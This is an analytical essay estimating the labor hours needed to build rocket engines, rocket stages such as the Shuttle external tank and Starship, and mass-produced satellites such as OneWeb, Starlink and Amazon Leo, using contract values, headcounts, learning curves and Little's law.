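Production volume probably explains more of the gap than anything else. Aerospace manufacturers commonly assume that touch labor per unit falls by 15 to 20 percent each time total output doubles. Output doubles about five times between the 12th engine (the middle of the RS-25 order) and the 400th Raptor, which would cut touch labor per engine to between a third and a little under half of its level at the 12th engine.

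Support labor should shrink even more. In Platten's sample program, support labor per unit fell by a factor of about 33 as the program matured and output grew. If two-thirds of the RS-25's hours are support labor, and at Raptor's volume this falls to between nearly nothing and the level of touch labor, volume would reduce total hours by a factor of roughly three to nine. Dividing the middle estimate of 35 by this reduction leaves a factor of about 4 to 10 for everything else.

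A moderately higher production rate wouldn't be enough. NASA officials told the auditors that Shuttle-era production had a larger workforce and a faster rate than the new line, but those engines still cost $104.5 million each to manufacture.

The RS-25's design accounts for part of the rest. Its builders wanted it to fly many times, and Ballard reports a certified life of 55 starts and 27,000 seconds of firing, but on SLS each engine flies once. The new version doesn't have to last as long, so its parts can be simpler, but it keeps the basic layout of an engine from the 1970s. Maser thought that further changes to the nozzle and powerhead could raise the saving from 30 percent to 50 percent. If the company achieves those targets, redesigning the existing engine will cut its cost by a factor of 1.4 to 2. NASA OIG's *NASA's Transition of the Space Launch System to a Commercial Services Contract*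 concluded that the RS-25's manufacturing efficiencies had not produced significant savings.

SpaceX could change much more between versions. Raptor 3, which first flew in May 2026, lacks the tangle of external pipes and wires that covered the first version. The head of the rival United Launch Alliance thought a picture SpaceX released of it showed a partly assembled engine. SpaceX says removing the heat shields and simplifying the plumbing saved nearly a ton of vehicle mass per engine. Fewer pipes and harnesses should mean less fitting and inspection, but some of that work may have moved into more complicated castings or printed parts, and Potter notes that SpaceX publishes no official schematics. Raptor 3 produces about 35 percent more thrust than Raptor 1, so even if each engine took as long to build, the hours per unit of thrust would have fallen by about a quarter.

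Purchasing rules add hours that have little to do with the hardware. Maser listed property management, data management, financial and technical reporting, and the oversight that NASA requires for engines that carry astronauts. Integration, testing and program operations come to $24 million per engine. Some of that pays for actual testing, but the total is about ten times the quoted price of a Raptor.

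NASA also pays for the RS-25 on cost-plus terms, reimbursing the contractor's allowable costs and adding a fee. The contractor therefore gains less from cutting hours than it would at a fixed price. SpaceX is its own customer for Raptor, so it keeps whatever it saves. The auditors thought NASA should have considered a fixed price for the last 18 RS-25 engines. NASA officials replied that the contractor hadn't yet built any new engines when it made its proposal, so early manufacturing costs were too uncertain.

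The BE-4 helps separate these causes a little. It has similar thrust, but Blue Origin sells it commercially and has no equivalent of the RS-25 contract. If the quoted prices are right, it costs between a ninth and under a third of a later RS-25, and 3 to 10 times as much as a Raptor. This is consistent with design and purchasing rules having a large effect and volume having another, though one engine with such a wide price range is weak evidence.

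Automation's share is the hardest to isolate. NASA and Aerojet Rocketdyne expected their 30 percent saving to come from 3D printing, fewer parts and better manufacturing practices, so automation can account for only part of it. The new RS-25 has more than 30 printed components and a robot welds its nozzle, but in late 2025 the nozzle was still the most time-consuming part to make. Some of Raptor's advantage may come from more automated machining or welding, but that can't be separated from the effects of a simpler design and a busier factory using the rates and prices.

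## How many labor hours go into a rocket?

A rocket stage or large propellant tank, excluding engines, seems to take from several thousand to several hundred thousand hours of labor. The upper stage of Falcon 9, which SpaceX builds every couple of days, is at the low end. The Space Shuttle's external tank and the two stages of Starship, which SpaceX still builds slowly, are at the high end. These are all estimates based on contract values, headcounts and output.

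### The Space Shuttle's external tank

The external tank held the liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the Shuttle's main engines, and NASA threw one away on every flight. Lockheed Martin and its predecessor built 136 of them over 37 years at NASA's Michoud factory in New Orleans (Eddy, 2010, *NASA Future Uncertain as Lockheed Ends Shuttle Tank Production*). The tank is a good guide to the work of building a rocket's structure because it had no engines and few moving parts. In *Lessons From Shuttle Development*, Odom, who managed the tank project for NASA for eleven years, compares it to the second stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, which used similar materials and welding techniques.

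NASA's *Space Transportation System* describes how workers built the oxygen tank, the hydrogen tank and the section between them on three parallel lines. They trimmed curved aluminum panels to fit, welded them into domes and barrels in large fixtures, and welded those into complete tanks. In each half of the middle section, they installed about 409 fasteners to hold the panels to the frames, and an automatic riveter then drilled and installed the rest. After pressure tests and X-rays, machines sprayed foam insulation over the large surfaces, and workers insulated the joints and brackets by hand. Workers then joined the sections, fitted the pipes, cable trays and wiring, and tested the finished tank for wiring faults and leaks before running a simulated flight.

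Much of this depended on special tooling. NASA's *Space Transportation System* (2015) says the factory needed more than 300 special tools, including 34 major fixtures, and cites Odom's estimate that NASA initially spent about $900 million on them. NASA was planning for 445 Shuttle flights at 60 a year, which would have brought the tooling cost down to about $2 million per tank. Over 136 tanks, it came to $6.6 million each. Odom writes that the project's managers knew 60 flights a year was "probably not realistic."

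The hours per tank can be estimated from the production contracts. About 70 percent of the money for the tank went to subcontractors, most of whom supplied materials. If the other 30 percent paid for labor and overhead at Michoud, dividing it by an hourly cost gives the hours. The RS-25 estimates used $100 to $200 an hour in today's money. Adjusted for consumer prices, that is about $33 to $65 in 1985, $44 to $87 in 1993 and $65 to $130 in 2008, the midpoint years of the three contract periods.

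| Contract period | Tanks | Contract value per tank | In-house share at 30% | In-house hours per tank (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1991 | 54 | $41.2 million | $12.4 million | 190,000–380,000 |
| 1984–2002 | 60 | $62.9 million | $18.9 million | 220,000–430,000 |
| 2006–2010 | 19 | $52.5 million | $15.7 million | 120,000–240,000 |

These figures include both touch labor and support labor. They could be too low, because NASA owned the factory and paid for some of its equipment and maintenance under separate contracts.

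The drop of almost half in the hours in the last row is probably misleading. The 1980–1991 contract also covered support at the launch site, while the 2006–2010 figure covers production only. The later tanks also took longer to build. A Lockheed Martin vice president told NASA that the lightweight tank, which the company made from the early 1980s, generally took about two years. Its successor took more than three years with the changes made after the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, when foam from the tank struck the orbiter's wing. Most of the improvements to the foam after the accident were to manual work, according to Odom, so the in-house share of the cost may have risen. If that share were 60 percent, a late tank would have taken 240,000 to 480,000 hours, and the apparent drop would disappear.

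A fair range for the whole program is therefore 120,000 to 480,000 in-house hours per tank. If production workers put in a third of those hours, as the industry's 1990s job mix suggests, touch labor was between 40,000 and 160,000 hours per tank. If suppliers received 70 percent of the price of a late tank, or about $37 million, their labor would add another 210,000 to 450,000 hours, based on the supplier revenues per employee used earlier, adjusted for inflation.

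Several changes saved labor on particular tasks. From 1984, a new plasma welding method required less cleaning and edge preparation and left fewer defects. In 1998, Lockheed Martin switched most of the structure to a lighter aluminum-lithium alloy. This alloy was so hard to weld and repair that the company later went back to the old one for the domes and the curved nose panels of the oxygen tank, which NASA says drastically reduced repairs. Lockheed Martin then adopted friction stir welding, which joins metal with a spinning tool without melting it, for about 700 feet of welds per tank.

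Design changes easily offset the savings. Engineers chose the new alloy so the Shuttle could carry more cargo, but it made each tank harder to build. The foam changes made the Shuttle safer but also took more work. Learning curves assume that a factory keeps making much the same product, but the external tank changed considerably over three decades.

The low production rate didn't help either. The last contract works out to about four tanks a year. Since each tank took three years, Little's law implies that about 12 were in progress at any time, taking up space in a factory that NASA had equipped for a much higher rate.

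### A ceiling for the Falcon 9 upper stage

SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9s in 2025, one every 2.2 days, and used up an upper stage on each. Its 6,000 or so employees in Hawthorne work about 12 million hours a year. If they only built upper stages, each stage would take about 73,000 hours, including its engine.

Even 73,000 hours is less than the lowest estimate for an external tank, which was far larger. The true figure must be a small fraction of that, because most of the site's employees work on other products or in offices. If 500 to 1,500 people work on upper stages, not counting the engine, each stage takes 6,000 to 18,000 hours. The staffing range is a guess, but the number of workers would have to be at least six times its upper end for a stage to take as many hours as an external tank.

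SpaceX's suppliers add some hours. Sacra puts in-house production of Falcon 9 at 70 percent. If that figure refers to labor, the total including suppliers is 9,000 to 26,000 hours per stage. Test crews in Texas would add a little more.

The calculation also assumes that SpaceX built as many upper stages in 2025 as it flew. It might have used some old stock, but a stockpile wouldn't last long at this launch rate. Few other rocket stages can be counted this well, since outsiders can see every launch.

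### From steel coil to Starship

Starship consists of a booster, called Super Heavy, and an upper stage, called the ship. SpaceX makes most of the structure of both at the Starfactory, a building at Starbase in South Texas that replaced a row of tents. Williams follows the vehicles through the site in *From Steel Rolls to Starship at the Starfactory*.

Starship production begins with coils of stainless steel, which robots cut and weld into rings. Robotic welding became standard with the third version of the rocket, which first flew in May 2026. Inspectors check dimensions, surfaces and welds at several points before the rings go to separate lines for ships and boosters.

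A ship has seven main sections. The nosecone takes the most steps, at least among those that Williams describes:

1. Workers bend and form steel into curved pieces and join them into a cone.
2. They fit two small propellant tanks that supply the engines during landing, along with bottles of high-pressure gas.
3. They attach the pins that hold the heat-shield tiles. A badly placed pin can leave a tile out of position during reentry.
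4. They add a backup layer of heat protection, the forward flaps and covers for the flap hinges.
5. The tiles go on over the backup layer. SpaceX has specialized machines for installing them.

Wccftech's *SpaceX Is Using Robots To Make Starship Rockets In Texas Shows Footage* describes a local outlet's footage of a welding robot making small changes to one nosecone while technicians work on another that already has its tiles. Workers also inspect the thousands of tiles after installation.

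Crews then roll the nosecone, already attached to the payload bay, into a tall assembly building called Megabay 2. A crane lifts it, the next section moves in underneath, and a turntable rotates the joint for welding. They repeat this for each section down to the engine bay. Most sections arrive with their tiles on, which moves tiling from the assembly building to the factory floor, where crews can work on several sections at once. The rear flaps go on last because they straddle two sections.

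Crews assemble boosters in Megabay 1. They stack the oxygen tank's five barrel sections over a few weeks and install a long pipe that carries methane down through the tank. They also add a separate oxygen tank for landing. Only one of the building's two turntables can hold the engine section, so crews have to lift the rest of the tank over it and then move both together. Finally, they build the methane tank and weld it to the oxygen tank by hand.

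Testing involves a lot more handling. Crews take each stage by road to a test site called Massey's, fill it with gas at ambient temperature, and then fill it with liquid nitrogen in two or three tests. They bring it back to install the engines and remaining hardware. Then they take the booster to the launch pad, or the ship to Massey's, for a test firing and bring it back for final checks. So each stage makes two round trips before it leaves for launch, and each trip takes time from crane operators, drivers, technicians and test engineers.

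On both the external tank and Starship, machines do much of the welding and cover large surfaces with foam or tiles, while people do the joints, brackets, plumbing and final fitting. Starship needs far more equipment than the external tank did, including flaps, landing tanks and engine mounts.

### How many Starships SpaceX builds

SpaceX was building one rocket a month in mid-2026, according to its president, Gwynne Shotwell. Forrester (2026) reports in *Shotwell* that she was aiming for two a week. The article calls the product a "Starship 'super heavy' rocket," which could mean a booster alone or a booster with a ship.

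In May, Elon Musk expected SpaceX to complete about 10 more ships and half as many boosters by the end of the year, according to *Elon Musk says Starship production pipeline is full* (2026), an article on an investor website. That would be about four ships and two boosters every three months.

Serial numbers suggest that output has been slightly lower. Booster 19 first went to the launch pad a few weeks before the May flight, and Booster 22 had its test firing in late October, according to *Booster 22 Just Fired! SpaceX Goes for a Double Catch* (SunkenCiv, 2026), a forum post that reproduces a YouTube channel's summary. Three boosters in six or seven months is about one every two months. Ship 40 flew around the beginning of August and Ship 43 was at the test site in late October, which is consistent with about one ship a month at most.

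These rates cover only stages that reach testing, and SpaceX may be assembling stages faster than it tests them. *Did SpaceX Discover A Starship Problem?* (SunkenCiv, 2026), another repost from the same channel, reports that three new ships were standing in Megabay 2 in October. *I got to tour SpaceX's Starfactory facility in Starbase, Texas* (Dinner, 2026), published after SpaceX invited reporters inside, says Starship inventory is "anything but lacking."

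Much of that inventory has been in production for months. NASASpaceflight's *TPS evaluations taking place at Starbase on next two Ships to fly* (2026) reported in January that ships up to number 48 were at various stages of assembly and preparation. If Ship 43 was among them, it had been in production for at least nine months when it was at the test site in October. Little's law also gives a cycle time of nine months for nine ships (40 to 48) at a throughput of one a month.

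SpaceX's goals are much higher. In June 2024, Musk said the Starfactory could make up to 100 ships a year, and that 1,000 a year would take more factories (Digital Trends, *Elon Musk gives a tour of SpaceX Starfactory rocket site*). The Gigabay is one of the buildings meant to help reach that rate. Jin reported in August 2026 that its frame was up and its walls were clad, but it was still unfinished (*Гигантский Gigabay, где будут собирать тысячу Starship в год, уже почти достроили*).

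| Rate | Date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rocket a month | June 2026 | Reported by the company | Forrester |
| About 10 ships and 5 boosters in seven and a half months | May 2026 | Forecast | *Elon Musk says Starship production pipeline is full* |
| At most about 1 ship a month, and 1 booster every two months | Late 2026 | Calculated from serial numbers | SunkenCiv, Williams |
| 2 rockets a week | June 2026 | Goal | Forrester |
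| 100 ships a year | June 2024 | Goal for the Starfactory | Digital Trends |
| 1,000 ships a year | June 2024 | Goal, with more factories | Digital Trends |

SpaceX's launch goals don't show how many Starships it will build, because it intends to fly each one many times. In August 2026, Musk predicted at least one flight a day in about a year (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month*). SpaceX has permission for 25 Starship launches a year from Starbase and has asked for 456 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year*).

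### Estimating Starship's hours

There is no published headcount for Starbase, so any estimate of hours has to start with a guess. If 2,000 to 4,000 people there work on Starship, they put in 4 to 8 million hours a year. If they build twelve ships and six boosters a year, each vehicle would take an average of 220,000 to 440,000 hours, and a complete rocket, made up of one ship and one booster, would take twice that.

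The figure includes everyone who designs, tests and launches the vehicles, so it overstates the work of building them. It also divides a year's hours among finished stages only, although some of that time went into ships still in the assembly buildings. But it leaves out work at SpaceX's other sites and at outside suppliers.

SpaceX's total headcount gives a firmer upper limit. About 14,000 of its employees work outside Hawthorne and Redmond. If all of them worked on Starship, each stage would take about 1.6 million hours, but many work on Falcon launches, Starlink equipment or AI.

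The central estimate is close to the one for the external tank, even though NASA and SpaceX operate very differently. Starship is a new product that SpaceX keeps redesigning and builds at a low rate, and Platten's figures showed that support labor adds many hours to each unit under those conditions. If the same workforce built 100 stages a year, the average would drop to between 40,000 and 80,000 hours per stage.

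The goal of 1,000 ships a year would require a much larger reduction. At today's estimated hours per ship, it would take 110,000 to 220,000 workers, or five to ten times SpaceX's entire staff. Experience alone probably wouldn't reduce the hours enough. If touch labor falls by 15 to 20 percent with each doubling of output, the thousandth ship would need between a third and a half of the touch labor of a current one. SpaceX would have to make up the difference with less support labor, a simpler design, more automation or more workers.

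### How reuse changes the calculation

For a rocket that flies once, labor per launch is the same as the labor to build it. For a reusable one, the build hours are spread over many flights, but each flight adds work to inspect and repair the vehicle:

labor per launch = build hours ÷ flights + refurbishment hours per flight

Suppose a partly reusable rocket like Falcon 9 has a booster that takes 40,000 hours to build and 2,000 to refurbish between flights, and an upper stage that takes 12,000 hours to build and is lost on every flight. The booster figures are invented, and the upper-stage figure is the middle of the range estimated above. None of these figures include engines. A booster that flies 10 times needs nine refurbishments, which take 18,000 hours in total, or 1,800 per flight.

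| Flights per booster | Booster build hours per flight | Refurbishment hours per flight | Upper stage hours | Total per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 52,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 12,000 | 17,800 |
| 30 | 1,300 | 1,900 | 12,000 | 15,300 |

Most of the labor savings from reusing a booster come in its first ten flights. After that, the upper stage accounts for most of the hours per launch, so making the booster last longer saves very little. Cutting the upper stage's hours by a quarter would save 3,000 hours per launch, which is more than would be saved by extending the booster's life from 10 flights to 30.

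The result depends heavily on refurbishment. If the booster needed 20,000 hours of work between flights, half as much as building a new one, the total would still be about 33,000 hours per launch after 30 flights. The Shuttle had this problem, and NASA used recorded maintenance task times to measure the work and study why preparing the vehicle for another flight took so long and cost so much. Each launch also used up an external tank that had taken Lockheed Martin 120,000 to 480,000 hours to build, regardless of how little work the orbiter needed.

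SpaceX wants to avoid both costs by recovering the ship as well as the booster. Ship 40, the first Starship that the company recovered from the ocean, arrived back at Starbase 78 days after launch for engineers to examine. As of late October 2026, SpaceX had not yet caught a ship at the launch tower, as it plans to do routinely, or reflown a booster of the current version.

If reuse works, SpaceX could launch very often without building many more Starships. At 12 new ships and six new boosters a year, 456 annual launches would require each ship to fly 38 times and each booster 76 times. At 330,000 labor hours per stage, the middle of the estimate above, construction would take about 13,000 hours per launch, compared with 660,000 if SpaceX threw both stages away.

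Refurbishment would then matter about as much as construction. A crew of 200 spending one 40-hour week on each returning ship and booster would add 8,000 hours per launch. Over 456 launches, that is 3.6 million hours a year, or the work of about 1,800 people. Replacing heat-shield tiles by hand could easily push the figure higher.

Reuse also tends to raise the labor hours per new vehicle, because the factory builds fewer vehicles. At 30 flights per booster, 165 Falcon launches a year would use up only five or six boosters. A production line that slow would normally need a lot of support labor per unit, but Falcon boosters can share staff and equipment with the upper stages, which SpaceX still builds at a rate of one every other day.

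## How many labor hours go into a satellite?

Plants that mass-produce internet satellites seem to use about 300 to 3,000 hours of labor per satellite. A large traditional satellite probably takes hundreds of thousands of hours, and perhaps millions. These are all estimates, and the low ones leave out suppliers' labor, which can be several times the labor at the final plant.

### Building satellites one at a time

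Contractors assemble traditional satellites largely by hand, according to Eccles, Hastings and Juranek (2020) of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programs. Technicians at several sites put each one together, inspect it, rework it, test it, track down faults and test it again. For US national security programs, the first satellite of a new design takes more than seven years on average from contract to launch, and each later copy takes about three. The copies differ because engineers correct problems and replace parts that are no longer sold.

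A satellite can sit idle for long periods during three years in production, because work often stops while people wait for a late part or try to explain a test failure. Multiplying crew size by schedule length would therefore overstate the labor hours, unless the crew worked on nothing else and never waited.

No manufacturer seems to have published the hours or staffing for a single large satellite, so the estimate must start from price. Tony Gingiss, then head of the satellite maker OneWeb Satellites, told Aerospace America in early 2019 that the company's small satellites cost, in some cases, a hundredth as much as a large communications satellite. OneWeb was paying under $1 million each, and other customers could expect to pay under $5 million. That implies a price of roughly $100 million to $500 million for a large satellite.

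If labor makes up 30 to 70 percent of the price and costs $100 to $200 an hour (about $77 to $155 in 2019 money), as in the engine estimates, a large satellite takes between 190,000 and 4.5 million labor hours. This range is too wide to give much more than an order of magnitude. A team of 100 people working full time for three years would put in 600,000 hours.

### Iridium's assembly line

Motorola showed in the 1990s that a factory could build satellites much faster. Its customer, the satellite phone network Iridium, needed 66 satellites in orbit. Eccles and colleagues count 98 in all, including spares and test models.

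Bary Bertiger, who ran Motorola's satellite business, explained in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Iridium* that a satellite normally stays in one place while one technician after another comes to add a piece. Motorola instead moved its satellites along a line, somewhat like cars. Bertiger said building one took 4.3 days, compared with several months by the usual method.

But SpaceDaily's *Iridium Rollout Continues Without a Hitch* (1997) says Motorola could produce a satellite in less than 25 days. The two numbers probably measure different things. If each satellite spent 25 days in production and a finished one came off the line every 4.3 days, Little's law gives about six satellites in the factory at once, which is plausible for an assembly line. In that case, "several months" should be compared with 25 days, and Motorola would have cut the cycle time by a factor of perhaps four to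 seven, rather than the 20 or more that Bertiger's figures suggest.

Converting either number to labor hours requires a headcount. At one satellite every 4.3 days, every 100 people on the program add about 2,500 labor hours per satellite, or 3,400 if Bertiger meant working days.

Most satellite makers hadn't worked this way because choosing cheap, reliable components one by one is good enough for a run of fewer than three satellites, according to the abstract of *Manufacturing Technologies, the Key to a 66 Small Satellite System*. For a long run, the paper recommends methods from car, appliance and cell phone factories, where managers optimize the program as a whole and continuously track cycle time and defects.

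Thales Alenia Space led the work on 81 next-generation Iridium satellites. Thales' *Iridium NEXT* gives a peak rate of five a month, compared with about seven a month for Motorola's original Iridium satellites. Thales shipped equipment to its American partner, Orbital ATK, and had engineering teams on both sides of the Atlantic, so a headcount at either company would have missed much of the labor.

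### OneWeb's plants in Toulouse and Florida

OneWeb, which provides internet service from low orbit, needed hundreds of satellites weighing about 150 kilograms each and formed OneWeb Satellites with Airbus to build them. The venture built the first 10 on a pilot line in Toulouse, France, where it tested the satellite and the production system. It then set up two copies of that line in Florida, near Kennedy Space Center.

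Each Florida line has four stations, one for each type of module:

- The propulsion module holds the fuel tank and thruster.
- The avionics module holds the flight computer, the star trackers that work out which way the satellite is pointing, and the wheels that turn it.
- The payload module consists of several panels with the communications antennas and equipment.
- The last station assembles the solar wings.

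Workers finish one module of each type in a shift, and joining the modules into a satellite takes less than eight hours. Each line can complete one satellite per shift, so the two lines together can complete two a day. Dubois and Klotz give the same capacity in *OneWeb Satellites Plant Heralds Industry Transition To Mass Production*.

The cycle time is much longer than a day, because each satellite also spends one to two weeks in a chamber that repeatedly heats and cools it. At ten satellites a week, 10 to 20 would be in the chambers at any time. Those weeks may add few labor hours, since a chamber needs little attention while it runs.

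Gingiss expected to employ about 250 people at full production. At the design rate, the calculation is simple:

250 workers × 40 hours ÷ 10 satellites a week = 1,000 hours per satellite

That is about 7 hours per kilogram. It covers assembly and test, plus whatever engineering and office work the 250 people did. Gingiss also gave a slightly lower rate of 35 to 40 satellites a month, which would raise the labor to between 1,100 and 1,200 hours per satellite.

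Gingiss said about 90 people could staff both lines for one shift. This gives 360 hours of factory-floor work per satellite, or 36 percent of the total. Production workers made up about the same share of jobs at missile and space vehicle plants in the 1990s.

It isn't clear which sites the 250 covered. Gingiss seems to have meant the whole company, which then had about 170 employees, roughly 90 of them in Toulouse. Area Development's *OneWeb Satellites and Airbus Open Production Facility on Merritt Island* (2019) quotes local officials who expected 250 jobs in Florida alone. A plant official told UPI in March 2019 that about 40 people worked there, and the company planned to grow that number to a little over 120 that year. At the design rate, a staff of 120 would put only 480 hours into each satellite.

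The plant averaged far fewer than two satellites a day. Airbus reported in February 2022 that 394 OneWeb satellites had been launched and another 34 were on the launch pad. Ten of the 428 came from Toulouse, so Florida had built at least 418 in the 31 months since its official opening, or about three a week. If 120 to 250 people worked there throughout, each satellite took about 1,500 to 3,200 hours. OneWeb's 2020 bankruptcy probably slowed production, and the plant may have had more finished satellites in storage. In a good month, the hours per satellite were probably much lower.

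### The work at OneWeb's suppliers

OneWeb's plant did only a small part of the total work. According to Airbus, each supplier mass-produced its own set of parts and sent them to the plant for assembly. RUAG Space, a European company, made the satellite frames at a new factory about 10 miles away.

Local officials estimated that the Florida plant would support 3,000 indirect jobs in the supply chain. If all 3,000 people worked full time on parts for ten satellites a week, they would add 12,000 labor hours to each satellite. At $77 to $155 an hour, that labor would cost $0.9 million to $1.9 million, about as much as or more than OneWeb was paying for the whole satellite.

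An estimate based on price is somewhat lower. If a satellite cost $1 million and the plant's own labor accounted for $77,000 to $155,000 of that, at most about $850,000 to $920,000 was left for parts. At the earlier range of supplier revenue per employee, adjusted to 2019 prices, that would pay for roughly 4,000 to 10,000 hours of upstream labor. The estimate based on the 3,000 jobs may be higher because it includes people who didn't make satellite parts or who also worked for other customers.

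A OneWeb satellite took roughly 5,000 to 11,000 labor hours at the planned rate, including suppliers' work. Automating all the work at the Florida plant would have eliminated only 10 to 20 percent of those hours.

### Starlink

SpaceX's Redmond plant was making about 70 Starlink satellites a week in early 2026, seven times OneWeb's design rate. At 40 hours a week, every 1,000 workers add about 570 labor hours per satellite, so the reported headcount of about 2,000 implies about 1,140 hours.

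If only half of those people work on production rather than design or running the network, the figure drops back to 570 hours. A range of 570 to 1,140 hours is reasonable, though it probably leaves out labor by the machinists in Woodinville.

SpaceX's figure is close to OneWeb's 1,000 hours but covers much more of the work, because SpaceX's Redmond plant makes many of the parts that OneWeb bought. Starlink satellites are also heavier. If they weigh 500 to 800 kilograms each, SpaceX uses about 0.7 to 2.3 hours per kilogram, compared with the 7 that OneWeb planned.

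The Redmond count still leaves out some supplier labor. SpaceX presumably buys at least some of the solar cells in its arrays today, since it plans to add cell production at its plant in Bastrop, Texas. It also buys computer chips.

SpaceX has raised its output considerably. *Washington State's Space Success Story*, published by Sen. Maria Cantwell's office around 2023, gives a rate of more than 30 satellites a week. An earlier headcount would be needed to tell how much of the increase came from fewer hours per satellite and how much from hiring.

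Hours per satellite also don't reflect improvements in the product. SpaceX says it cut the manufacturing cost per unit of internet capacity by a factor of about three between the first Starlink satellites and the V2 Mini, and expects a factor of nine with the V3. If labor per unit of capacity fell in proportion to cost, it dropped by about two-thirds with the V2 Mini, which could happen even if each satellite took just as long to build.

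### Amazon Leo

Amazon opened a factory in Kirkland, Washington, in April 2024 to build satellites for Amazon Leo (formerly Project Kuiper), its competitor to Starlink. That year Amazon had hired more than 120 people to operate the factory and was aiming for 200. It expected a peak rate of five satellites a day, up from an earlier plan for four. An employee at the plant said in an Amazon article that some facilities build only four a year.

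In May 2026, Amazon vice president Rajeev Badyal said the factory could make "tens of satellites a week," up from one a month just over a year earlier, according to GeekWire. With 200 workers, one satellite a month is about 35,000 hours each. At 30 a week, the capacity Amazon has since given, the same workforce would spend about 270 hours per satellite. The hands-on work can't have shrunk by a factor of 130, so most of the gap must arise because any ramp-up distorts the headcount method.

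Amazon has produced fewer satellites than its capacity allows, partly because it adjusts output to the availability of rockets. Jewett reported in October 2026 that the company had reached 1,000 satellites (*Amazon Hits 1,000 Sat Milestone; Blue Origin Bolsters Sat Manufacturing*). If it built nearly all of them after the spring of 2025, it averaged around 13 a week. With 200 workers, that is about 600 labor hours per satellite.

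These figures resemble OneWeb's 360 hours on the factory floor more than its 1,000 hours for the whole staff. Amazon's goal of 200 referred to manufacturing jobs, and much of the engineering is done at a separate site in Redmond. The Kirkland staff assemble solar arrays, but Amazon also has 190 suppliers in Washington state alone. The factory may have more than 200 workers by now, in which case the estimates are too low.

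Amazon's next factory gives another rough check. In December 2026, Amazon (2026) announced a 700,000-square-foot satellite plant at the Port of Seattle and a research campus in Bellevue. The two sites will add 1,400 jobs, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon Leo invests $2 billion in Washington satellite facilities, adding 1,400 jobs* (2026). Seattle DJC's *Amazon leases huge new Terminal 106 industrial building* (2026) reports that the investment will triple production. If that means adding 60 satellites a week to Kirkland's 30, the 1,400 people would work a total of about 930 hours per satellite. Many of them will do research, so the factory's share should be lower, but the new satellites could be larger and take more work.

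### York and military satellites

York Space Systems builds satellites in smaller numbers. Via Satellite (2025) reports that York had more than 670 employees and that "substantially all" of its sales came from the Space Development Agency, a Pentagon organization that is putting a large military network into low orbit.

York's satellites have launched in groups of 21, and SpaceDaily reported in 2025 that another group would follow before the end of the year. If the company builds 21 to 42 satellites a year, its staff work 32,000 to 64,000 hours on each one. The production rate is a guess, since York may have spent several years building satellites that launched close together.

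Estimating from sales gives a similar result. York took in $280.9 million in the first nine months of 2025, which is about $375 million a year, or $9 million to $18 million per satellite. With the same assumptions about labor's share and hourly cost, each satellite takes 13,000 to 125,000 labor hours.

York's figure is dozens of times higher than OneWeb's planned 1,000 hours, but much of the difference arises because York's figure counts all 670 of the company's employees. Washington Technology's *York Space Systems files for public offering* (2025) notes that York also makes components for larger satellites and has expanded into software, antennas and data connections. Production volume also contributes to the difference, since OneWeb planned to build as many satellites in a month as York might build in a year.

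### Comparing the estimates

All the hours in this table are calculated, and they exclude supplier labor except in the OneWeb row labeled as including it. Starlink's hours per kilogram depend on the assumed mass.

| Satellite | Hours each | Hours per kg | Workers included | Payload, solar arrays and electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large traditional satellite | 190,000–4.5 million | not calculated | All staff at the main contractor | Varies by contractor |
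| York | 32,000–64,000 | not calculated | Whole company | Some made in-house; share unknown |
| OneWeb, planned rate | 360 | 2.4 | Factory floor | Assembly only |
| OneWeb, planned rate | 1,000 | 7 | Planned staff of 250 | Assembly only |
| OneWeb, average to early 2022 | 1,500–3,200 | 10–21 | 120 to 250 staff | Assembly only |
| OneWeb, planned rate with suppliers | 5,000–11,000 | 33–73 | Plant and direct suppliers | Included |
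| Starlink | 570–1,140 | 0.7–2.3 | Half or all of the Redmond staff | Arrays, antennas and lasers included; chips and some cells bought |
| Amazon Leo, at capacity | 270 | not calculated | 200 factory workers | Array assembly included; rest unclear |
| Amazon Leo, average to October 2026 | 600 | not calculated | 200 factory workers | Array assembly included; rest unclear |

A small satellite does less than a large one, so comparing hours per satellite overstates the savings. Gingiss said a OneWeb-type satellite had, in some cases, an eighth of the capacity of a large communications satellite. Eight of them would take 40,000 to 88,000 hours including suppliers, which is still less than half of the lowest estimate for the large one. But small satellites in low orbit generally don't last as long. SpaceX expects its satellites to be useful for three to five years. If an operator replaced all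 eight small satellites twice during the life of the large one, the total would be 120,000 to 264,000 hours, which overlaps with the low end of the range for the large satellite.

### How simpler designs save labor

Satellite makers achieved much of this reduction by changing what they build and how they test it. OneWeb used few robots because Gingiss's team found that skilled technicians were cheaper.

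Eccles and colleagues recommend designing satellites with fewer parts, fewer fasteners and fewer levels of assembly, and shaping the parts so that they fit together only one way. Removing a part also removes several tasks. Suppose a satellite has 1,000 bolts, and each takes three minutes to install, two to inspect and one to record. The bolts take 100 hours of labor, and a design with half as many would save 50 hours.

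Dividing the satellite into modules lets four groups at OneWeb's plant work at once, and a problem with one solar wing doesn't delay the people working on the flight computer. This mainly shortens the cycle time, but it also saves labor if technicians spend less time waiting.

A stable design saves support labor. Eccles and colleagues advise manufacturers to freeze the design before full production begins, whereas makers of traditional satellites often change it between units. Each change requires new drawings, new instructions and often new tests. OneWeb also stuck to proven technology, which leaves fewer unexpected problems to investigate.

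### Testing less, and earlier

On a traditional program, testing continues until launch. Contractors "check, recheck, test, retest, verify, and reverify" the hardware, as Eccles and colleagues put it, because the customer may have only one satellite and can't repair it in orbit. Makers of large constellations can move most of that effort to the start of the program.

Engineers first build satellites or components that will never enter service and test them well beyond the stresses expected in flight. Full qualification testing uses up the hardware's entire design life. Engineers may also push parts until they break to find weak points. A company that plans only a few satellites can rarely afford to sacrifice one, so it usually tests the first flight satellite at levels that use up only a little of its life.

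The labor of qualifying a design is spread across all the satellites built to it. If qualification takes 50,000 hours, it adds 10,000 hours per satellite in a run of five, but only 100 in a run of 500. After qualification, the factory can give each new satellite shorter, gentler tests for assembly mistakes rather than design flaws.

Amazon says its new methods reduced the testing time for each satellite from months to days. Little's law shows why this was necessary. At 30 satellites a week, a two-month test would keep about 260 satellites in testing at any time, compared with about 13 for a three-day test, and the plant would need enough chambers, floor space and technicians for all 260.

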